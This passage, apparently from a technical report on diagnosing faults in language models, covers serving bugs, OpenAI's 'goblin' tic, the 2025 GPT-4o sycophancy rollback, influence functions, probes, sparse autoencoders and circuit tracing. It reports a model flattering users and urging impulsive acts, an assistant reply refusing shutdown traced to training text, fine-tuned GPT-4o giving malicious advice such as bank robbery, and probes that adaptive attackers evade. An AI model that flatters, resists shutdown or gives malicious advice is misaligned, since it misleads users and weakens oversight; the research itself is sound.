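The same symptom can have different causes. Claude Opus 4.6 also produced text in the wrong language, but because of its training data. OpenAI's coding tool Codex sometimes switched languages in mid-sentence. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, attributes this to a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model can choose, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Running the same weights with different serving software helps to tell these cases apart. If the problem goes away, the original software is the likely cause.

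Anthropic had another quality problem in spring 2026, this time in Claude Code, the product built around the model. Its report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, attributes the problem to a lower default level of reasoning, an instruction to write briefly, and a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but the bug cleared it on every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive.

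The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated change hid it in most sessions, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. When they later gave two Claude models the faulty code and the code around it to review, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't. The instruction to write briefly had also passed weeks of testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one score. Fortune (2026) reports that some users had cancelled their subscriptions by then.

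### Which faults engineers find reliably

Engineers are good at finding faults that stop a run. Meta deliberately caused about 1,500 failures that made training jobs hang, and its diagnostic tool identified the right machine in 97.8% of cases. Engineers can also find silent bugs in code when they have a trusted version to compare it with, but a new architecture may not have one. Amazon's system couldn't check the layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash because the independent code it needed didn't exist yet.

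Intermittent faults take longer to find, and studying one case in depth can mislead. In *Core dump epidemiology*, Bronson (2026) describes crashes in a data service behind ChatGPT that seemed to contradict every explanation. OpenAI's engineers sorted a year of crashes automatically and saw that they had mixed up two problems, a machine that miscalculated and an 18-year-old bug in a software library. The library bug caused a crash only if an interruption arrived within a window of about a ten-billionth of a second. The chance of this was roughly one in 100 million each time the program handled a certain kind of error, but an overloaded machine could handle 10,000 such errors a second, enough for a crash about every three hours.

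Small losses of quality in a model already in use are the hardest to catch. In both of Anthropic's episodes, users complained before the company's tests detected a problem. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests after the first episode, but its tests initially failed to reproduce the faults in the second.

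## How do developers trace an unwanted behaviour to the training data or the rewards?

If the code and the chips worked correctly, an unwanted behaviour usually comes from the training text, the example answers, or the scores used in reinforcement learning. The developer has all of this on file, but there is a huge amount of it, and the part responsible may not look much like the behaviour it caused.

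### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced its models' habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, which grew more common starting with GPT-5.1. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when users complained that the new model was overfamiliar and staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" a few times asked staff to include it in the checks. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. No test score had fallen, and OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming.

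A few months later, GPT-5.4 used the words even more, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one of these, "Nerdy", came with an instruction to be playful and enthusiastic. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as other ChatGPT responses. OpenAI would have expected the mentions to be spread more evenly if the model had just picked up an internet trend.

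The instruction explained part of the pattern, but the habit also seemed to grow from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers generated during RL that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Comparing answers to the same task ruled out the possibility that the words were just common in tasks that tend to score well.

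This still didn't explain why goblins also appeared in other settings, since OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy instruction. The team tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without that instruction, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The model uses the same weights in every setting, so a habit rewarded in one can easily spread to others.

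OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which contained the creature words, so the model used those words more often as training went on. OpenAI then reused some of the model's answers as SFT data, which taught the habit again. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

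OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex as a stopgap. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and ruled out mentioning such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The habit was still in the weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

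In the published account, every step relies on counting words, comparing outputs or searching data, and none on reading activations. (Reading activations did lead researchers to the faulty data behind the early Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English questions in other languages.) Counting worked well here because "goblin" is a rare and distinctive word. The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the behaviour is strong, but the account doesn't include the most direct test, which is to repeat the training with only that reward removed.

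### The update that flattered users

A year earlier, OpenAI dealt with a more serious fault that was much harder to count. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the model flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

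The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably made the problem worse. In a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

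OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy because some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI's launch checks also included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial was a poor way to catch this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the new reward had trained the model to get.

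By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then changed its launch process:

- It began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch checks.
- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good.
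- It planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing.

The rollback fixed the fault for users but didn't show which change had caused it. OpenAI says only that each "may have played a part". It could have tested this by training versions with one change left out at a time, but its account doesn't describe such an experiment. OpenAI also had no single word like "goblin" to search for. A person or another model has to judge whether an answer is sycophantic, because a search for flattering words would miss an answer that calmly encourages a bad decision.

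### Estimating what one training example did

Both investigations depended on staff having a good idea of where to look. Training-data attribution is a more general approach that scores every training example by its effect on a particular behaviour. The obvious way to calculate the score is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the two models. Doing this for a million examples would cost $7 billion, even for a small model that costs $7,000 to train.

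Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to modern machine learning. The formula is:

influence = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*,θ)

- θ is the full list of trained weights.
- *z* is the training example.
- *L*(*z*,θ) is the model's loss on that example, and ∇*L*(*z*,θ) is the gradient of this loss, with one number per weight.
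- *f*(θ) is whatever the developer wants to explain, such as the log-probability of the word "goblin" after a certain prompt. ∇*f*(θ) is its gradient.
- *H*, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives. It records how the gradient of the average training loss changes as each weight changes. *H*⁻¹ is the inverse of this table.
- The small ᵀ turns the first gradient on its side, so that multiplying everything together gives a single number.

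The formula is easiest to understand from right to left. The gradient ∇*L* shows which way the example pulls the weights. *H*⁻¹ then adjusts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training examples, so a pull has more effect in directions that the rest of the data hardly constrains. Finally, ∇*f* converts the change in weights into a change in behaviour. The minus sign appears because training moves the weights against the gradient.

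The result, the example's influence, is the rate at which *f* changes as the example gets more weight in the average loss. Each of the *N* training examples has a weight of 1/*N*, so the estimated effect of removing one is its influence multiplied by −1/*N*.

A toy model with a single weight, θ, illustrates the calculation. The training examples are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each is *L*(*z*,θ) = ½(θ − *z*)². The average loss is lowest when θ equals the mean of the examples, which is 4. If a developer wants to know how much the 10 contributed to this value, *f*(θ) is θ.

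1. The gradient of the loss on the 10 is θ − *z* = 4 − 10 = −6.
2. The second derivative of the loss is 1 for every example, so *H* = 1. The gradient of *f* is also 1.
3. The influence is −(1 × 1 × −6) = 6.
4. Removing one of four examples changes its weight by −¼, so the predicted change is 6 × −¼ = −1.5, and the predicted mean is 2.5.

But the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. If the 10 gets an extra weight of ε, the exact mean is (4 + 10ε) ÷ (1 + ε), which is 2 when ε is −¼. The formula is wrong because this expression is a curve, and the formula follows a straight line with the curve's slope at ε = 0. For a mean of *N* examples, the formula gives (*N* − 1)/*N* of the true change, which is 75% with four examples and 99.9999% with a million.

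So this error hardly matters with a large dataset. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a simple classifier of handwritten digits with 55,000 training images, and its predictions closely matched what happened when they removed images and retrained. The formula has other errors when applied to a large neural network, and more data doesn't remove them.

### What has to be approximated in a large model

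The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that only one setting of the weights achieves it. Developers of language models stop training well before that point, and many different settings can fit the data equally well. *H* may then have no inverse. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) replaced *H* with a similar table and added a small constant along its diagonal so that the result could be inverted. The modified formula estimates what would happen if training put a little more weight on the example while keeping the model close to its present state. It does not estimate the effect of retraining from scratch, which could change the model much more.

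*H* is also far too large to store. The largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied had 52 billion weights, so the full table would have 52 billion rows and columns, about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. They treated each layer as independent of the others and approximated its part of the table with two much smaller tables, a method called EK-FAC. They also used only the feed-forward parts of the network, leaving out attention.

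Each training example then needs its own gradient, and a full gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the pretraining text. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues searched all 365 million passages of training text for a model with 8 billion weights in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). Their method, TrackStar, compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. The compressed gradients still filled 87 terabytes.

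Despite these approximations, the results can be informative. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training passages that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction story in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. Another influential passage described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. For a model with 810 million weights, the top passages were about bishops and coalition politics, and only had words such as "continue" and "existing" in common with the reply.

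The team concluded that such replies come mainly from imitating similar characters in the training text. But a fine-tuned model wrote the reply, and the team calculated the influences on the pretrained version, so the results leave out any contribution from fine-tuning. The team also found that influence was usually spread over many passages, so deleting the few most influential ones might change little.

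Some researchers doubt that better approximations would be enough. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They partly blame the approximations and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. Their more basic objection is that a change in the weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in what the model does.

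### Do these methods beat plain text search?

A developer can also find training examples with a search engine. The usual baseline is BM25, a decades-old formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words. BM25 takes little compute and doesn't use the model, so an attribution method that can't outperform it is hard to justify.

Chang and colleagues found that BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a given fact, such as where a college is located. BM25 put such a passage in its top ten 84.5% of the time, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But when the team trained the model for one more step on each retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer more than two and a half times as much as BM25's did.

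So a passage that states a fact is not always one the model learned it from. Many of the passages TrackStar identified as influential mentioned only one of the two names involved, or strengthened a general expectation about the kind of answer. Such passages can help with debugging. When the model wrongly gave the language of the word "Présent" as English, for example, one of the influential passages was a web page that repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" over and over. For a developer who wants to change what a model does, a passage's influence matters more than whether it states the answer.

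BM25 also has an advantage when the query and the training text use the same names. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage by changing names in the training data, for instance from Microsoft to Google. The model then learned a false fact, and the text that taught it matched the query less closely. With an 8-billion-weight Llama model, BM25's top 50 results included 31% of the relevant examples, while those of a method that compares gradients included 63%. Comparing the model's activations on the query and the training text also found 63%, and took less computation because it didn't require gradients.

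The same benchmark included a task closer to ordinary debugging, in which each method had to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples that Jiao and colleagues had hidden among 10,000 harmless conversations. WildGuard, an existing classifier for harmful text, scored 0.83 out of 1. LESS, the best of the gradient methods, scored between 0.63 and 0.70 depending on the model. When the researchers added examples of an assistant safely refusing toxic requests, WildGuard's score barely changed, but LESS fell to between 0.37 and 0.52 because it often mistook the refusals for unsafe examples. A developer who relied on LESS could therefore delete the data that makes the model safer.

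More recent work has found one reason gradient methods fail. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns a certain value, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. When one document taught each fact, a well-known gradient method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 documents per fact, it found less than 10%. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the form of the question reduced its score to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout, partly because the functions had distinctive names.

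The loss caused this problem. If the model gives probability *p* to the correct token, the gradient of the usual loss, −log *p*, contains a factor of (1 − *p*). Once the model has learned a fact and predicts the correct token with 99% confidence, that token's gradient is a hundredth of what it would be without the factor. The few tokens that state the fact therefore count for very little, and averaging over the whole document obscures them further. Yu and colleagues used a different loss, −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], whose gradient lacks this factor, and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document.

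Together the two changes raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In one test, a simple gradient comparison went from 1% to 100%. The new loss also helped on an older benchmark of real facts. With it, removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retraining the model reduced accuracy by 40%, compared with 8% before. All the answers in the invented tasks were a single token long, so it isn't clear how well the fix would work for a behaviour like sycophancy, which runs through a whole reply.

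Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter check on pretraining in *Under the Influence*. They used small models and the standard influence formula, without Yu and colleagues' changes. They trained one model on all the data and another on the same data without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then tested three influence methods on the cases that only the first model got right, where the removed sentences must have caused the difference.

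| What the removed sentences contained | Share of such sentences in the influence methods' top ten, at best | How BM25 compared |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few …" and similar | 86% | Worse |
| Word order in questions | 51% | About the same |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 51% | Worse |
| "Himself", "herself" and similar | 30% | Better (100%) |
| Facts linking two names | 35% | Worse |

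BM25's poor result on facts is partly due to the test. The researchers ranked sentences by their score for a right answer minus their score for a wrong one, which left BM25 with only the name of the answer to search for. BM25 did much better when they ranked sentences by their score for the right answer alone.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to trace a fact to its source. The model trained on Wikipedia had learned about 660 of the facts that its training text supported. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mentioned both names in a fact, and for rarer names those that mentioned either, only 261 of these facts disappeared. Their search will have missed some spellings, and models can also guess a fact from related ones. Among the most influential sentences, 66% mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both.

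Other new methods may do better. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), for example, reports a method that combines gradient steps in both directions and beats BM25 at explaining whole sentences that a model has written. For now, a developer has good reason to try text search first when the behaviour involves distinctive words, as it did with the goblins. Gradient methods are more useful when the responsible examples may be worded differently. With either approach, the developer needs to remove the examples it finds and train again to confirm that they caused the behaviour. Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most toxic, and the retrained model was safer.

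### Searching for patterns that nobody suspected

Text search and influence functions start from a behaviour that somebody has already noticed. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) start from the data instead. They pass each document through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, and use an SAE to list the features that become active. The SAE has about 65,000 features, so each document gets a long list of labels covering its topic, tone and format. The reader can be a different model from the one under investigation, because the aim is to describe the text.

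The researchers then look for features that occur together more often than by chance. Many such pairs are obvious, like "dog" and "pet", so they keep only those whose labels have little to do with each other. To test the method, they planted ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones, including some in Croatian full of emojis. The SAE picked out the odd combinations. A language model that read the same texts found them only some of the time, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the order.

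They also tried the method on the SFT data for Tulu 3, an open model that Ai2 built from Meta's Llama 3.1. In a sample of 10,000 examples, responses to prompts with features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation tended to have a feature for "hope", because many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The phrase came from a formatting instruction that the dataset's creators gave the model that wrote the answers. The language model used for comparison did not detect this pattern.

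Jiang and colleagues then tested whether Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase. They wrote new prompts that varied in five ways, such as whether the problem had several parts or involved a named character. Tulu 3 used the phrase, while Meta's chat version of the same Llama model never did. The phrase even appeared in answers to programming problems with several parts and a character, and it was less common when a problem had neither. So the model had learned to associate the phrase with incidental features of the mathematics problems as well as with mathematics itself.

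Once the SAE has processed a dataset, researchers can reuse the labels for other questions. In the team's comparisons of different models' responses, this took between an eighth and a half as many tokens as having a language model read everything. But the labels are sometimes wrong, and the method can find only patterns that the SAE has features for. It also produces many pairs, and a person still has to decide which ones matter. Even in the Tulu 3 case, the researchers could not tell whether Ai2 had meant the model to learn the phrase.

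## How are a model's internal activations broken down into parts that people can read?

The larger Olmo 3 produces a list of 5,120 numbers for each token at each layer, and nothing in the list shows which numbers relate to Portuguese, sarcasm or a request for help with a crime. Researchers can look for one such property at a time, or they can try to split the whole list into features and then work out what each feature stands for.

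### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from activations, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. To train one, researchers collect prompts with the property and prompts without it, run the model on all of them, and record the activation *x* at one layer. The probe then calculates a probability:

*p* = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*)

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and *b* is a single number. The dot product *w*·*x* multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds the results. The function σ(*s*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ) turns any total *s* into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to lower a loss, which is −log *p* on prompts with the property and −log(1 − *p*) on the others. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

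Suppose activations had only two numbers, and training gave *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1. For the activation (1.5, 0.5), the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability is 0.82. If the developer chose a threshold of 0.9, this prompt would get through. We can picture the list *w* as a direction, and the probe measures how far the activation extends along it.

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and found that classes became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led Google DeepMind to use probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes add little computation because the model already computes the activations they use. The team's best probes were more elaborate than linear ones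 and classified prompts about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

A linear probe usually averages its score over all the tokens, so a few harmful tokens in a long prompt barely change the result. If 20 harmful tokens score 5 each and 10,000 harmless ones score −1 each, the average is about −0.99. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long prompts with probes that use the highest scores instead of the average. Their probes still did little to stop attackers who kept adapting their prompts.

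It can also be hard to know what a probe has learned to detect. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests kept their accuracy when the researchers moved them from a base model to two models derived from it. But on a new set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one dataset also didn't work on another, so developers have to measure the false alarm rate on their own data.

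An accurate probe shows that an activation contains some information, but the model may not use it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) calls this disconnect between the probe and the model a main limitation of the method. For example, a probe might correctly identify nouns from a model's activations even if that information has no effect on the next word the model predicts.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a model uses a property by removing information about it from the activations and checking whether the model's predictions change. Researchers train a probe to find the property, delete the probe's direction from the activations, and repeat with a new probe until no linear probe can find the property. If the predictions stay the same, the model probably wasn't relying on the property, at least in a form a linear probe can read. Belinkov reports that researchers who ran this test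 concluded that probes don't always identify properties the model uses.

A probe also needs labelled examples of a property that somebody has thought of, so it can't reveal anything unexpected.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Researchers can sometimes work out what a neuron represents without labelled examples, by looking at the texts that activate it most and seeing what they have in common. This works if the neuron stands for one thing, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated.

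The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that a network stores more features than it has neurons. It gives each feature its own direction and lets the directions overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the model needs features for Portuguese, computer code and sarcasm. It could use three directions spaced evenly around a circle:

- Portuguese: (1, 0)
- Code: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Sarcasm: (−0.5, −0.87)

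When only Portuguese is present, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot product is 1 with the Portuguese direction and −0.5 with each of the others. If later layers treat negative results as zero, they get the right answer for all three features. But the first neuron is nonzero whichever feature is present, so nobody could label it by looking at it alone.

The arrangement works less well when features occur together. When Portuguese and code are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and each feature reads as 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely active at the same time. It also works better with more dimensions. With 5,120 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.014 (on a scale where identical directions score 1), so there is room for far more than 5,120 features with little interference.

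*Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can become polysemantic for other reasons.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the hypothesis is right, each activation is roughly a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. An SAE tries to learn the directions and the strengths from a large collection of activations, without any labels. Its first half, the encoder, calculates a strength for every feature:

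*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)

For feature *i*, the list *e*ᵢ and the number *b*ᵢ work the same way as *w* and *b* in a probe. ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The encoder resembles millions of probes trained together, except that nobody has specified what each one should detect.

The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the strengths. It multiplies each feature's direction *d*ᵢ by its strength, adds up the results, and adds a fixed list *c*:

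*x̂* = *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Training then lowers this loss, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and is weighted by λ. Without the penalty, an SAE could mix thousands of features to rebuild each activation, and none of them would need to mean anything. The penalty includes the length ‖*d*ᵢ‖ because otherwise the SAE could make every strength tiny and every direction very long, which would reduce the penalty without making fewer features active.

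Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions from the previous example exactly, *b*ᵢ and *c* are zero, and λ is 0.4.

1. The activation is (−1, 1.73), which is the code direction multiplied by 2.
2. The encoder's dot products are −1 for Portuguese, 2 for code and −1 for sarcasm. ReLU turns these into 0, 2 and 0.
3. The decoder multiplies the code direction by 2 and gets the original activation back, so the reconstruction error is 0.
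4. The penalty is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which is also the total loss.

However, a strength of 1.8 would give an error of 0.04 and a penalty of 0.72, for a lower total of 0.76. Training with this loss therefore makes features look weaker than they are, which researchers call shrinkage. Some newer SAEs avoid shrinkage by not penalizing strength. Instead, they keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero. OpenAI trained one for GPT-4o that has 2.1 million features and keeps 64 for each token.

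### The features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic first used SAEs to find readable features in a language model with a single layer. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic's customers were using at the time. Anthropic trained three SAEs on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variation in the originals.

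About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves about 12 million live features, so Amodei's figure of over 30 million features in this model probably includes the dead ones.

Features get their labels from the passages that activate them most. To check four labels, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well each one fitted about 1,000 passages. Passages that activated a feature strongly nearly always fitted its label, while those that activated it weakly were often only loosely related. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for instance, also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The team had more difficulty measuring how reliably a feature responds whenever its subject comes up.

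The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the sparse autoencoder (SAE) only on text. When they held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude started to describe itself as the bridge.

Another feature responded to errors in computer code, including a misspelled variable name, a division by zero and invalid inputs. It worked in several programming languages but didn't respond to spelling mistakes in English prose. The feature also affected how the model handled errors. When the researchers raised its activation on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they pushed the activation below zero on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug.

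The features were also easier to interpret than neurons. The team had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then use the descriptions to predict when each would be active. Its predictions were better for the features. For 82% of the features the team checked, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3, so the SAE's features were not simply copies of those neurons.

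But the list is far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Rare subjects were less likely to have a feature. The researchers estimate that a subject mentioned once in a billion tokens would get its own feature only in an SAE with about a billion live features.

### When labels mislead

Two features can have almost the same label but do different things. In the May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to be about green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature was about the colour codes used in web design. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed that feature, the model gave the code for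 blue.

Features that looked similar differed in which later features they influenced. Researchers tested whether this information helped identify the right feature in ten groups of similar-looking features, where only one feature in each group affected the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group, and the researchers scored the position of the right one from 0 (first) to 1 (last). The average score was 0.457 when Opus saw only the passages that activated each feature, which is barely better than guessing. It improved to 0.381 when Opus also saw the later features. Even with all the available information, it was 0.355. A developer therefore can't rely on descriptions to pick out the feature behind a fault and has to test each candidate.

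There are also too many active features to read. With 300 active features per token, a 1,000-token reply produces 300,000 feature strengths, and many of the features are about grammar or particular words. In the June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson average the activations over a whole reply before training the SAE. They tried this on a reply that wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE were about numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the SAE trained on averages was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

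Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, chose the averaged features as the better description of the whole reply 77% of the time. But it picked the right reply out of ten only 74% of the time using averaged features, compared with 95% using ordinary features, because averaging loses information about specific words.

### Tracing how features affect one another

An SAE shows which features are present at one layer, but not how they lead to the answer. An attribution graph is a diagram that traces how features lead to the answer for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of the transcoder's features reads the running vector at one layer and helps to imitate the feed-forward output at that layer and every later one. Google DeepMind trained this kind of transcoder for its two smallest Gemma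 3 models.

The researchers substitute these features for the feed-forward parts to get a "replacement model". On its own, it is only a rough copy. In tests with an 18-layer model, its most probable next token matched the original's on about half the prompts, after the team had left out the easy ones. To study one prompt, they therefore add a correction at each layer for whatever the features missed. They also fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. The outputs then match exactly on that prompt, and each feature's direct influence on a later one becomes a simple product:

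influence of *s* on *t* = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

Here *a*ₛ is the strength of the earlier feature and *w*ₛₜ is the weight of the connection between the two. If a "Texas" feature has a strength of 3 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, the "Texas" feature contributes 1.5 to the "say Austin" feature's input. The "say Austin" feature's total input is the sum of all such contributions.

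Even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so software removes the less important ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and corrections, which still account for about 80% of the behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed these main steps:

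1. "Dallas" activates features for Texas.
2. "Capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital city.
3. Together these activate features that favour the word "Austin".

The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the model was using two routes at once.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers had to check it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. Claude then named the capital of another state. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave an answer that wasn't a capital. Both results fit the graph, and so does the earlier experiment, where swapping Texas for California changed the answer to Sacramento.

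The team got satisfying insight from these graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. The method also leaves out an important part of the computation. Because it fixes the attention patterns, it can show what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. And a graph can predict the right output while misrepresenting how the model computed it, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates in a toy model.

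Other developers can use the method on their own models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, reports that researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations have replicated and extended it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, training the transcoder for a 9-billion-weight Gemma model takes about 3,844 chip-hours, which costs roughly $6,000 to $12,000 at Denain and Wu's prices.

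### Comparing a model before and after harmful training

OpenAI has used SAEs to investigate a fault called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also led it to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues got the same effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice about a single subject, such as health or law. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance gave robbing a bank as its first suggestion when asked for ways to make money quickly.

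The team looked for the cause by comparing the models' features before and after this training:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test questions and used the GPT-4o SAE to measure the average strength of each feature in both.
2. They ranked the 2.1 million features by how much they had increased, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They added each of these features to the original model's activations, and a GPT-4o grader judged whether the answers became malicious. They tested the 40 with the strongest effects at a range of strengths and kept ten.
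4. They read the texts that activated these ten most strongly.

Step 3 is necessary because a feature can increase without causing anything. The four features with the largest effects were:

| Feature | Texts that activate it most | Misaligned answers when added to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned persona | Quotes from morally questionable characters | 57% |
| Sarcastic advice | Long passages of satirical bad advice | 43% |
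| Sarcasm and satire | Satirical reported speech | 38% |
| Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters | 23% |

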